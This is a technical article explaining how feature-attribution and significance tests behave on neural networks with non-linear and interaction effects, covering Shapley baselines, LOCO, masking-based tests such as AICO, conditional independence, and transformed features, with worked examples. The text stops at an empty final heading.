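# Non-linear and interaction effects in feature-attribution audits of neural networks

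## Inputs, transformed features and the questions an audit asks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, which a training procedure tunes until the function's outputs fit a set of known examples. Its inputs might be a loan applicant's age, income and debts, and its output the probability of default. A feature-attribution audit measures how strongly a trained network relies on each input, usually giving one score per input. These scores are easy to interpret when the output rises or falls steadily with each input separately, but hard to interpret when the network squares an input or when two inputs have little effect except in combination.

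Banks have formal reasons to run such audits. In April 2026 US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on checking models with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which covers conventional statistical models and AI other than generative and agentic systems. The guidance is not binding, but it recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to force a change. It also lists interpretability measures among the ways to check that a model's design is sound. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reports similar advice from insurance supervisors, that an insurer could deploy a complex system only together with attribution tools. The concern is that a model could underprice risks or discriminate unlawfully without anyone noticing. The same paper warns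 that the tools themselves can be inaccurate and unstable. In medicine, *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes showing attribution scores to six clinicians who wanted to predict complications after heart surgery.

Scientists use audits for a different purpose, to learn about their subject. In one example from mathematics, a proof could settle whether the audit had led to a true result. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, studied knots, which are closed loops in space. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature, a whole number from the algebraic side of the theory, from measurements of the knot's geometry. Nobody had connected the two before. The network was right on 78% of knots it had not seen, against 25% for a chance baseline. For each input, they then computed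 how much the network's error changes when that input changes slightly, and averaged the size of this change over all the knots. Three inputs stood out: the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation, μ, and the longitudinal translation, λ. A new network with only those three inputs did as well as the original.

Guided by this, the mathematicians defined the "natural slope" Re(λ/μ), the real part of λ/μ. When λ is a real number, the slope equals λ·Re(μ) / (Re(μ)² + Im(μ)²), which contains a product, two squares and a ratio. The audit scores had identified λ, Re(μ) and Im(μ), but not how to combine them. A linear model using only the slope also reached 78%. The mathematicians' first conjecture about slope and signature was false for some specially built knots, and they proved an amended version.

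### Transformations before the network and inside it

Davies and colleagues also altered their data before giving it to the network. They split each complex number into two columns, rescaled every column, and turned categories into one-hot codes (one column per category, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others). The recorded measurement is the original input, and a column computed from it is a transformed feature. Squares, logarithms, bins and ratios that a developer computes beforehand are also transformed features. No column contained the combination of λ and μ, so the network had to learn something equivalent to it internally during training.

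An attribution method scores whichever columns the auditor selects, so the audit result depends on whether the developer or the network transforms a feature, even when the arithmetic is identical. If the developer supplies the square of age as a separate column, that column gets its own score, and age may get little or none. If the network squares age itself, the method attributes the whole effect to age.

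One-hot coding can greatly increase the number of columns. In the US census dataset used in Patel (2026), *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, it turns 12 inputs into 106 columns, so occupation alone would receive 15 separate scores. Davies and colleagues faced the same problem on a smaller scale and reported only the largest score in each group of codes. They did this for simplicity, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer it over other choices.

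Coarsening an input can also change its attribution score. Patel trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees, so not a neural network, though the attribution method is the same), froze it, and then gave it ages rounded to the midpoints of bins. With three bins of roughly equal headcount, everybody between 44 and 90 became 67. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of the people examined. But depending on the binning, between 45% and 94% of them kept the same class while their score for age shifted by more than nearly all the random variation of the scoring method. The median change in the ranking of inputs was small. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking after binning, but that is an extreme case, on different data. Patel also points out that the forest receives a different age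 after binning, so the shift is not entirely the fault of the explanation.

Zytek and colleagues distinguish model-ready features, in the form that suits the model, from an interpretable feature space, in the form that suits someone who has to act on the result. Their best evidence comes from child-welfare screening, where social workers used a risk score from a linear model with over 400 features. Linear models are about as transparent as models get, and the features had readable names, but most of the confusion and distrust still came from the features, one of which read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Zytek and colleagues' proposed remedy is partly to reverse transformations for display, such as by squaring a square root or merging one-hot columns into one category. They add that developers, who want to know what the model does, are often better off with the model-ready columns. Converting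 a displayed value is simple, but converting its attribution score is a separate problem.

Some transformations that were once applied before the model now happen inside it. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a network for tables that is trained in advance on synthetic datasets and then makes predictions for a new table directly. Earlier versions relied on quantile transformations of the columns beforehand. The new version instead encodes each cell inside the model, partly by its rank within its column. A skewed column and its logarithm have the same ranks, but the model also receives the exact magnitudes, so it can still distinguish them. Because the ranks are computed inside the model, an auditor who scores the table's columns does not see them.

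Some evidence suggests that this is a general trend. In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared leaving a table unchanged with 26 ways of preparing it, including logarithms, bins and interaction columns. Across eight classification datasets, the best preparation improved macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights all classes equally, by a median of 1.21 points for the first TabPFN and 0.25 for version 3. Even these small gains overstate the benefit, because Wu and colleagues picked the best preparation with hindsight, and the typical one did not help. If stronger networks need fewer hand-made columns, more of the squaring and multiplying will happen inside the network, where no column name records it.

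### Reliance of the model and effects in the world

The bank's auditor wants to understand the bank's model, whereas Davies and colleagues used their network to study knots. A method that suits one of these purposes can be wrong for the other.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on records of 25,535 people from a US health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then scored these four inputs and body mass index, which the model did not use, with two methods that differ in how they fill in a value hidden from the model. The interventional method takes values from the whole dataset, ignoring what is already known about the person. It gives body mass index a score of zero, as it should if the audit is about the model. The observational method fills in what is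 typical of people who share the known values. It gives body mass index credit, because that index carries information about waist circumference and the other inputs.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and observational scoring depends on the use. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision, and on real loan data, setting the top-ranked inputs to their averages cut the predicted risk of default much faster when the ranking was interventional. To show a use that favours observational scoring, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40. This half of the argument is weaker because the response was artificial and simply additive. The benefit also seems to come from spreading credit over correlated genes,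 whether the scoring or the model does it, since a model that spreads weight over correlated genes gave better rankings under interventional scoring too.

Neither version measures a causal effect, meaning what would happen if somebody changed the quantity itself. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, stress that most attribution methods measure associations relative to some reference, and that a causal reading needs assumptions users rarely state. In the knot case, getting from the network to the mathematics took retraining, counterexamples and a proof.

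### Baselines and the Shapley value

A feature attribution, as *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) uses the term, divides one prediction among its inputs. Saying that an income of 30,000 lowered somebody's score requires another income to compare it with. This reference value, called the baseline, replaces the input whenever the method removes the real value. According to Sarpong and Commey, common baselines include zero, the average of the data, and rows drawn at random from the training data.

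The most widely used rule for dividing the prediction is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it splits a joint payoff among players. Write v(S) for the model's output when the inputs in the set S have their real values and all others have their baseline values. Start with everything hidden, reveal the inputs one at a time, and note how much the output changes at each step. The Shapley value of input i is its average change over all n! orders in which n inputs can appear:

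φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S is the set of inputs revealed before i in the order concerned.

If a model multiplies two inputs, g = a·b, at a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, with both baselines at zero, the output is 0.4 when both inputs are revealed and 0 otherwise. Whichever input is revealed second therefore gets credit for the whole 0.4. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.2.

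If the baseline of b changes from 0 to 1, revealing a first raises the output from 0 to 0.8, and revealing b then lowers it to 0.4, so a gets 0.8 and b gets −0.4. In the other order, b gets 0 and a gets 0.4. The averages are 0.6 for a and −0.2 for b. The model and the prediction are unchanged, but b's attribution has gone from positive to negative.

Shapley values are guaranteed to add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output, and with a fixed baseline, an input that never affects the model gets exactly zero. People often cite a theorem that only the Shapley value satisfies a certain list of such properties. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the theorem assumes a given v, while in practice users choose v, and different choices give very different scores. The calculation above supports their objection, using a model with two inputs and one multiplication.

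### A function with three zero slopes

Consider a model that computes exactly

f = x1² + x2·x3 + 0.1·x4

with four independent inputs, each spread uniformly between −1 and 1. Independence keeps the example simple, because the interventional and observational versions then agree.

An obvious first audit is to fit a straight line to the model's outputs. When inputs are independent, the best slope for an input is its covariance with f divided by its variance. For x1, the covariance is the average of x1³, which is zero because positive and negative values cancel. For x2, it is the average of x2² times the average of x3, or 1/3 × 0, and the same holds for x3 by symmetry. Only x4 has a nonzero slope, so the best line is 1/3 + 0.1·x4. x4 accounts for 1.6% of the variance of f, compared with 43.7% for x1² and 54.6% for x2·x3, but an auditor who trusted the line would report that x4 is the only input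 that matters.

The average absolute gradient and Shapley values do better than the slopes. The average absolute gradient measures how steeply f changes with the input, ignoring direction, much like the measure in the knot study. The table compares all three scores, with Shapley values for one prediction, at x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0.8, x3 = 0.5 and x4 = 0.5.

| Input | Best straight-line slope | Average absolute gradient | Shapley value, baseline zero | Shapley value, baselines drawn from the data |
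|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.083 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| x3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| x4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The gradients and the Shapley values show that all four inputs affect the output. But the score for x1 changes sign between the last two columns, because its square, 0.25, is above zero and below the average square of 1/3. The scores of 0.2 for x2 and x3 don't reveal that the two inputs are multiplied, since the sum 0.25·x2 + 0.4·x3 would produce the same scores at this point. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) describes this as a limitation common to the most popular attribution methods, which score inputs one at a time. Its simplest example is the phrase "not good", whose meaning depends on the two words together.

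Suppose a developer supplies x1² as a column and a statistical test finds it significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so strong a result if the column had no effect. Is x1 then significant too, even though the slope of x1 itself is exactly zero? Raising x2, meanwhile, increases the output when x3 is positive, decreases it when x3 is negative, and has no effect on average over x3. What should the auditor tell the analyst, who reads the audit and acts on it, about x2·x3?

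## What it means for an input to be significant

Whether x1 is significant depends on the null hypothesis, the exact statement of "no effect" being tested. At least five null hypotheses are in use for trained networks, and x1 is significant under some but not others. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. An auditor working at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, and so wrongly flags about one in twenty of the inputs that have no effect.

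The example is still f = x1² + x2·x3 + 0.1·x4, with four independent inputs spread uniformly between −1 and 1.

### A zero slope and a zero derivative

The oldest null hypothesis comes from linear models. The auditor fits the line β0 + β1·x1 + … + β4·x4 and applies a t-test to

H0: βj = 0.

The best slope for x1, x2 and x3 is zero, so the null hypothesis is true and more data will not help the t-test reject it.

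The derivative ∂f/∂xj is the rate at which the output changes when xj moves and the other inputs stay put. If it is zero everywhere, xj has no effect on f. Horel and Giesecke (2020), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, condense this into one number per input:

H0: λj = 0, where λj = E[(∂f/∂xj)²]

and E is the average over the data.

In the example the derivatives are 2·x1, x3, x2 and 0.1. Their averages are 0, 0, 0 and 0.1, the same as the slopes, because x1² falls to the left of zero as steeply as it rises to the right. Squared derivatives cannot cancel, and their averages are 4/3 for x1, 1/3 for both x2 and x3, and 0.01 for x4. Absolute values would also prevent cancelling, but Horel and Giesecke's theory requires a differentiable score, and squares separate steep slopes from shallow ones more sharply. If f is linear, λj is βj² in their version, and the null hypothesis is the same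 as the t-test's.

The size of λj depends on the input's units. Recording age in months instead of years divides the derivative by 12 and λj by 144, so ranking inputs by λj makes sense only if they are on a common scale. A categorical input, such as occupation, has no derivative, so λj is not defined for it.

### Removing an input and masking it

Another family of null hypotheses concerns accuracy. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) proposed leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, where "covariate" is the statistician's word for an input. The auditor trains one model with all the inputs and another without xj, then compares their errors on new data. In the notation of *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025), the null hypothesis is

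H0: ψj = 0, where ψj = E[ℓ(μ−j(X−j), Y) − ℓ(μ(X), Y)].

Here Y is the outcome, μ predicts Y from all the inputs X, μ−j predicts Y from all the inputs except xj, and ℓ measures the error, for example as the squared difference.

Retraining is expensive, so an auditor may prefer to keep the trained model f and mask xj with a baseline. The null hypothesis is then that masking does not make the predictions worse:

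H0: the typical value of ℓ(f(x with xj masked), y) − ℓ(f(x), y) is zero or less.

"Typical" can refer to the mean or to the median, and the choice turns out to matter a great deal.

Masking and removal give different scores even for x1. A model retrained without x1 predicts the average of x1², which is 1/3, and its squared error rises by the variance of x1², 4/45 or about 0.089. Masking x1 at its mean of zero sets x1² to zero, its lowest possible value, and raises the squared error by the average of x1⁴, which is 0.2. The table gives the scores for an outcome without noise.

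| Score | x1 | x2 and x3, each | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the best line | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average squared derivative | 1.333 | 0.333 | 0.01 |
| Rise in squared error after removal and retraining | 0.089 | 0.111 | 0.0033 |
| Mean rise in squared error after masking at zero | 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.0033 |
| Median rise in squared error after masking at zero | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.0025 |

Given enough data, all four inputs count as significant under every score except the slope. But x1 is four times as important as x2 by the derivative and slightly less important than x2 by removal, because the derivative measures steepness while removal measures how far the output moves in total.

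For some models, removal and masking also lead to different conclusions about whether an input matters at all. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) describe a model that computes x1 − x2, where x2 is an exact copy of x1 and the outcome is unrelated to either. The model's output is zero for every real case. Shuffling x1 between cases raises the squared error from 1 to 3, and the same calculation gives an error of 2 when x1 is masked at zero. Removing x1 and retraining the model does not raise the error. Masking raises it only because it creates combinations of x1 and x2 that never occur.

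### Conditional independence

The most demanding statement of "no effect" is that xj carries no information about the outcome for somebody who already knows the other inputs:

H0: P(Y | X) = P(Y | X−j).

Statisticians call this conditional independence. It concerns the outcome's whole distribution, including its spread. Ewald and colleagues give the example of an input that changes only how widely the outcome varies around its average. The best model under squared error ignores such an input, so removal and masking both score it at zero, even though conditional independence does not hold.

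*Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner* (Dai, Shen and Pan, 2022) proved that if xj is conditionally independent of the outcome given the other inputs, removing it does not increase the best possible model's error, whatever the error measure. The converse, that xj is conditionally independent if removing it does not increase this error, holds for cross-entropy, the usual error measure for predicted class probabilities, but not for squared error. An auditor who reports that an input is "not significant" therefore has to name the error measure as well as the test.

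The phrase "who already knows the other inputs" matters as much. Ewald and colleagues consider two fair coins and an outcome that is 1 when exactly one of them lands heads. Each coin alone gives no information about the outcome, but together they determine it, so screening inputs one at a time would discard both. Ewald and colleagues also give the opposite case, in which the outcome equals x1 and x2 is a slightly noisy copy of x1. Here x2 predicts the outcome very well on its own but adds nothing once x1 is known.

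Significance is hard to test on a finite sample. *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* (2025) adapts a theorem that the estimate of ψj is normally distributed around the true value in large samples, which would give a p-value directly. Dai and colleagues point out that this result fails exactly when the null hypothesis is true. The two trained models then converge on the same predictions, so the differences between their errors shrink towards zero, and small remaining errors from imperfect training can exceed the standard error.

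Their remedy is to add random noise to each difference, or to measure the two models' errors on separate halves of the test data. Adding noise reduces the power to detect real effects much less than splitting the data does. In simulations with 10,000 samples and groups of five inputs, the noise version missed a real effect in 11% of runs in the hardest of three settings, while the split version missed it in 81%.

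### A derivative test for networks with one hidden layer

Horel and Giesecke tried their test on a longer relative of f:

Y = 8 + x1² + x2·x3 + cos(x4) + exp(x5·x6) + 0.1·x7 + noise,

with an eighth input that does nothing. The inputs were independent and uniform between −1 and 1. On 100,000 samples they trained a network with one hidden layer, meaning a single row of computing units between inputs and output, and estimated λ for each input. The estimates for x1, x2 and x7 were 1.31, 0.332 and 0.0101, close to the exact 4/3, 1/3 and 0.01.

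To decide whether an estimate is too large to be due to chance, they derived how λ behaves for an irrelevant input in very large samples. The resulting formula has to be evaluated numerically, and they offer two ways to do this. The series version adds up the first few terms of a series of sine and cosine waves. The discretised version draws 500 random networks and calculates the threshold from them. They then repeated the whole procedure on 250 new datasets.

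| Input | Linear t-test | Network test, series version | Network test, discretised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to x6 | 5–10% | 100% | 100% |
| x7 (linear effect) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| x8 (no effect) | 4% | 35% | 0% |

Each entry is the share of datasets in which the input was significant at the 5% level under that test. For the six inputs with curved or joint effects, the t-test did hardly better than chance. The series version produced seven times as many false positives as it should have, and Horel and Giesecke suspect that it underestimates the random variation in λ. They call the discretised version's result perfect, which seems generous. A test at the 5% level should produce about 12 false positives in 250 datasets, and this one produced none, which suggests that its threshold is so strict that it could miss weaker effects. The experiment had no weak effects to detect, since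 even x7, the weakest relevant input, contributes 33 times as much variance as the noise.

Horel and Giesecke repeated the discretised test with correlated inputs and again found all seven relevant inputs, with false alarms in 0.4% of datasets. However, the irrelevant x8 was uncorrelated with everything else, so the experiment did not test the dangerous case, in which an irrelevant input is correlated with a relevant one.

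The theory also relies on a limit on how complex the network's functions can be, and this limit holds for networks with one hidden layer but not for deeper ones. It further assumes that the inputs vary continuously and can occur in every combination, which is not true of one-hot codes or of data that include both a variable and its square.

Horel and Giesecke were less strict in practice, applying the test to 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, with inputs that include the number of the month. They found 64 of the 68 inputs significant at the 5% level. With samples this large, significance alone rules out few inputs, and the size of λ is more informative. On standardised inputs, λ was 1.64 for the last sale price and 0.057 for the floor area.

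### Permutation tests for association and for curvature

*Permutation-Based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* (Mandel and Barnett, 2024) tests the same null hypothesis, that the derivative is zero everywhere, and uses the same average squared derivative, but gets its threshold by retraining the network on shuffled data. Each of 500 repetitions shuffles the column xj, which destroys any connection with the outcome, then retrains the network and recomputes the score. The p-value is the share of these scores at least as large as the original one. The method requires no theory about the network, so it also works for deeper networks, but it takes 500 retrainings per input.

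They pair this association test with a test for non-linearity, whose null hypothesis is

H0: ∂f/∂xj = c everywhere, for some constant c.

If the derivative is a constant c, the input has a straight-line effect. This includes an input with no effect, for which c is zero. The test subtracts the average derivative from the derivative for each case, draws a smooth curve through the differences, and measures how far the curve is from flat. For comparison, Mandel and Barnett create artificial outcomes in which the effect of xj is linear. They fit an additive model, which sums a smooth curve for each input, but use a straight line for xj. They then shuffle the model's errors, add them back to its predictions, and retrain the network on these new outcomes.

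With only 500 samples and 300 simulated datasets, the non-linearity test gave these rejection rates at the 5% level:

| True effect of the input | Share of datasets in which the test rejected linearity |
|---|---|
| Linear | 5% |
| Square | 100% |
| Cube | 100% |
| Sine wave | 86% |
| Absolute value (a sharp corner) | 94% |

This is a harder and more convincing trial than one with 100,000 nearly noiseless samples, but it covers only effects of one input at a time. The derivative of x2·x3 with respect to x2 is x3, which varies but averages zero at any given value of x2. If the smooth curve is a function of x2, as seems natural, it will be flat, and the test will not detect the product.

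Mandel and Barnett report a more serious weakness in the association test. Shuffling xj also destroys its correlation with the other inputs, so the comparison data differ from the real data in more than one respect. The false-alarm rate for an irrelevant input was 5% with independent inputs, 9% when correlations averaged 0.13, and 32% when they averaged 0.60. They took these correlations from real records of concussed and healthy teenagers, whose questionnaire items overlap. Most audited datasets will resemble these records more than independent noise.

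In the concussion data, with 544 records, the tests for association and curvature gave sensible results together. A network predicted how many symptoms a teenager reported. The severity score, based on the same 22 symptoms, was significant on both tests (p below 0.001), and its curve bends visibly. An emotional-symptom score was significant for association but showed no sign of curvature (p = 0.91). In data on genes and Parkinson's disease from 2,890 people, the network test identified the same two genes as an ordinary linear model, so it added little there.

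### AICO

Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2026), in *AICO*, two of whom had worked on earlier neural-network tests, dropped derivatives in favour of masking. AICO needs no retraining and works for any model with any number of layers. For each case in a test set, it computes the feature effect

Δ = ℓ(f(x with xj masked), y) − ℓ(f(x), y),

with the mean as the baseline for a continuous input. For a category, the baseline is the most common value other than the real one. If Δ is positive, masking made this prediction worse. The null hypothesis is that the median of Δ is zero or less.

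The test counts the positive Δs. If the median is exactly zero, each Δ has an even chance of being positive. Out of 100 cases, 59 or more would then be positive 4.4% of the time, and 58 or more would be positive 6.7% of the time. To make the false-positive rate exactly 5%, the test rejects at 59 or more, and at exactly 58 it rejects with a probability of about one quarter. An auditor who doesn't want to randomize can report the p-value at 58 as an interval, 0.044 to 0.067. The test doesn't assume a large sample or a particular distribution shape, but it does require the cases to be independent.

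Giesecke and colleagues simulated data with 19 inputs, 12 of which affected the outcome, some through squares or products. They compared AICO with LOCO and with two tests of conditional independence, the conditional permutation test and the holdout randomization test. In 1,000 repetitions with 10,000 training and 5,000 test samples, all four methods found all 12 relevant inputs every time. The false alarms at the 5% level differed:

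| Test | False alarms, five isolated irrelevant inputs | False alarms, two irrelevant inputs correlated with each other |
|---|---|---|
| AICO | 0.3–0.8% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Conditional permutation | 4.2–7.7% | 5.3–7.4% |
| Holdout randomization | 4.1–5.9% | 4.5–6.0% |
| LOCO | 9.0–10.1% | 11.8–12.5% |

AICO was also more than a thousand times faster than the next fastest of these tests. The false-alarm comparison is a little unfair to LOCO, because it counts a false alarm whenever a test flags an input that has no effect in the simulated world. LOCO as tested compares two particular trained models, which may really differ slightly in accuracy even when the input has no such effect. Giesecke and colleagues defend AICO in the same way, arguing that if a trained network has come to depend on a useless input, a rejection is correct about the network even though it is wrong about the world.

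Masking one of the two correlated inputs sets it to its mean, while the other may keep an extreme value. Such combinations were very rare in training, so the network's output for them is unreliable. In 2,000 larger experiments, there were 117 false alarms for one input and 118 for the other. When Giesecke and colleagues instead replaced each masked value with a prediction from the other inputs and averaged three networks, the counts fell to 0 and 1.

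AICO also has a "stand-alone" version, which masks every input and then reveals one. It would not detect x2 in the running example, because revealing x2 while x3 stays at zero leaves the product at zero. In the simulations, two inputs that act only through their product were never significant under this version.

Giesecke and colleagues applied the main version of the test to a deep network that predicts the next month's status of mortgages around Los Angeles, from "current" to "foreclosure". At the 1% level, 17 of 28 inputs were significant. The loan's current status was by far the most important, with a median effect of 0.560, followed by the national mortgage rate at 0.006. The mortgage rate's p-value of around 10⁻⁶⁶ is hard to take literally, because the test treats tens of thousands of loans as independent even though all loans in a given month faced the same national rate.

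### When an input matters to a minority

AICO counts the cases in which an input has a positive effect, so it is robust against a few extreme errors, but an input can be very important to 30% of people and still fail the test. Suppose the outcome equals x for the 30% who have a mortgage and zero for everyone else, where x has mean 0 and variance 1 and is unrelated to having a mortgage. A perfect model would have a positive feature effect for 30% of cases and an effect of exactly zero for the other 70%, which Giesecke and colleagues count as non-positive. Among 10,000 cases, about 3,000 effects would be positive, and rejecting the null hypothesis requires about 5,080. The test therefore does not reject it, and a larger sample makes no difference.

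Every other null hypothesis is false in this example. The slope is 0.3, the average squared derivative is 0.3, and removing x raises the squared error by 0.3. Even the classical t-test would detect x with a few hundred cases.

A real network would rarely give effects of exactly zero. Its small errors would make some of the remaining 70% slightly positive and others slightly negative. If they split evenly, 65% of all cases would be positive, and the test would easily reject the null hypothesis. Whether x is found significant therefore depends on meaningless errors for people to whom x does not apply. Models built from decision trees are more likely to produce exact zeros because they give identical outputs over whole ranges of an input.

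In the credit example in *AICO*, an input that was not significant overall came close to significance at the 1% level in a subgroup. The model, an ensemble of decision trees, predicted default for 7,500 Taiwanese cardholders. Nine of its 23 inputs were significant at the 1% level: six months of repayment status, marital status, sex and age. Education was not (p about 0.85). Among the 4,029 single cardholders, its p-value was between 0.012 and 0.013, which is significant at the 5% level but not at 1%. Among married cardholders, education was again not significant. Giesecke and colleagues read this as evidence that education helps to predict default for single borrowers. The evidence is weak, because a search through 23 inputs in several subgroups will produce a few p-values near 0.01 by chance.

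The most recent payment amount is a clearer warning. Its median effect was −0.012, several times the size of the 0.002 for marital status, so masking it changed the predictions noticeably, and for most cardholders it improved them. This is probably because a few large payments pull the average up, so masking makes most people look like better payers than they are, and most people do not default. Predictions for defaulters would get worse, but there are fewer of them. Because this input is not significant under the test, an analyst could easily conclude that the model does not use it, when it evidently does.

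Unlike the median, the mean counts large effects on a minority of people. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) defines LOCO in both versions and finds that inference for the median holds under weaker assumptions. In an audit, this advantage doesn't justify using the median alone when the people most affected by an input are few, as they often are in lending or medicine. Reporting both versions would take almost no extra work.

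### Choosing a null hypothesis for an audit

If a regulator wants to know whether a bank's model uses marital status at all, the auditor can change that value in real records and see whether the output changes. No significance test is necessary, because one changed output shows that the model uses the input. The average size of the output changes shows how much the input affects the model. Accuracy tests are unsuitable here, since a model can rely heavily on an input that makes it less accurate.

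AICO is the right test for whether an input improves the existing model's predictions for most of the people the model is applied to. A bank deciding whether to stop collecting an input needs LOCO, because the bank would retrain the model without that input. A scientist who wants to know whether a gene carries information about a disease beyond the other genes needs a test of conditional independence. Horel and Giesecke's test can partly substitute for one, but it covers only the average outcome and holds only within the limits of their theory. The zero-slope test is safe only when somebody has already shown that the effects are roughly linear.

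LOCO is easy to misread when one input can substitute for another. A score of zero for marital status may mean that it doesn't help the model predict, or that household size and joint accounts carry the same information, in which case dropping the column changes very little about how the model treats married people. In an extreme case, a developer supplies both x1 and x1² for the running example. Removing x1 doesn't raise the error, because f depends on x1 only through its square. Removing x1² doesn't raise it either, because a flexible network can compute the square from x1. Both columns get a LOCO score of zero, but removing them together raises the error by 0.089.

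## When a significant transform of one input shows that the input matters

Auditors often test a column that a developer computed from an input, such as the square of age or a flag for applicants over 60, when the analyst wants to know about age itself. A significant result for the column is usually evidence that the input matters too. This follows from a short argument about conditional independence, and most mistakes in applying it come from overlooking one of its premises.

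### The argument

If the outcome Y is independent of an input x given the other inputs Z, then Y is also independent, given Z, of any column T(x) computed from x. For example, x could be age and T(x) whether a person is over 60. If people with the same income and debts default at the same rate at every age, then those over 60 must default at the same rate as those under 60, because each group's rate is an average of identical rates.

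Constantinou and Dawid (2015), in *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference*, prove the general version, known as decomposition:

if Y ⊥ x | Z, then Y ⊥ T(x) | Z for every function T,

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". The expected value of anything computed from Y, given T(x) and Z, is an average over the values of x that share the same T(x). If each of those values leads to the same expectation, so does their average. Read backwards, this means that if Y depends on T(x) given Z, it depends on x given Z.

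Getting from a small p-value for T(x) to a claim about x takes four premises:

1. T uses x and nothing else.
2. The test holds the other inputs fixed, and no other column made from x.
3. The test is valid, meaning that at the 5% level it flags T(x) at most 5% of the time when Y is independent of T(x) given Z.
4. "Significant" means the same thing for T(x) as for x.

### Columns that contain more than the input

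A debt-to-income ratio clearly depends on more than income, so features like it need a separate argument. Other features violate the first premise less obviously. For example, some developers replace each postcode with the default rate of its residents in the training data, so the new value depends on outcomes as well as postcodes. If a postcode has only one resident in that data, its value is that resident's outcome. The feature will then help predict default on the training data even if postcodes are irrelevant.

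Rounding can have a similar effect. If a developer took the logarithm of exact incomes, but the audited table lists income to the nearest thousand, the logarithm contains information that the income column lacks. The logarithm could therefore be significant even if the rounded income is not.

### A square beside the original input

In a linear model, a squared column normally appears next to the input it came from:

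y = β0 + β1·x + β2·x² + terms for the other inputs.

The usual test of the squared term has the null hypothesis β2 = 0, meaning that the relation between x and y is a straight line. A small p-value is evidence that the relation is curved. It does not show that x matters more than it would with a straight line, because a steep line has β2 = 0 and even a barely visible curve becomes significant with enough data.

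The coefficient of x itself is even easier to misread in such a model. Suppose risk depends on age as 0.01·(age − 40)². This expands to 16 − 0.8·age + 0.01·age², so the coefficient of age is −0.8. If the developer records age as years above 40, that coefficient is zero. The predictions are identical, but a t-test can find age significant in one version and not in the other. The coefficient of the square is 0.01 in both versions.

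In a test that assumes nothing about the shape of the relationship, x² adds no information once x is known, because x determines x². Constantinou and Dawid also prove that Y is always independent of x given x so, by decomposition, Y is independent of x² given x. A significant x² beside x in such a test is therefore a false positive. The linear model can find x² significant only because it restricts the effect of x to a straight line.

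The second premise is stricter than it needs to be. A property called weak union guarantees that if Y is independent of x given Z, it is still independent of x after any column computed from x is added to Z. So if a flag for "over 60" is significant alongside a flag for "over 40", that still shows that age matters. If "over 60" is not significant, though, that may only be because "over 40" already captures the effect.

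### What a significant transform says about shape

People often read a significant squared term as proof of a U-shape, in which the effect of x reverses direction. *Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) reanalysed a published survey in which 188 workers rated their AI use and their supervisors rated their creativity. The square of AI use was significant, and the original paper concluded that creativity peaks at moderate use and then declines.

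Simonsohn checked this with a two-lines test, which estimates one average slope for low values of x and another for high values, and accepts a U-shape only if the slopes have opposite signs and both are significant. The result was far from significant (p = 0.81). He attributes the apparent decline to the low end of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, 38% of the AI-use ratings were between 1 and 2, where creativity rose steeply, and under 10% were between 6 and 7. A parabola that rises steeply and then flattens must eventually fall, regardless of the few points at the high end. Without the lowest ratings, the decline disappeared.

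This is a general problem with fitting parabolas. In *Two-lines*, Simonsohn (2017) reports that quadratic regression can have a 100% false-positive rate when testing for U-shapes. For example, it can classify y = log(x) as U-shaped. The logarithm always rises, but it is curved, so a test for curvature correctly rejects a straight line. A reader also found a case where the two-lines test gave about 20% false positives, with more noise in one part of the range than in another. Simonsohn corrected this by using standard errors that allow for uneven noise.

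Bins reveal even less about shape. Suppose applicants' ages are spread evenly from 20 to 80, and the default rate is five percentage points higher on average for people aged 60 or over than for everyone else. The rate could be flat up to 60 and then jump by five points. It could also rise steadily by a sixth of a point per year, because the two groups' average ages, 70 and 40, are 30 years apart. A 45-year-old is 3.3 points riskier than a 25-year-old under the steady rise, but no riskier under the jump. The bin is significant and age matters in both cases, but an analyst who takes "age is significant" to mean that 25-year-olds and 45-year-olds differ in risk may be wrong.

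### Tests that flag irrelevant columns

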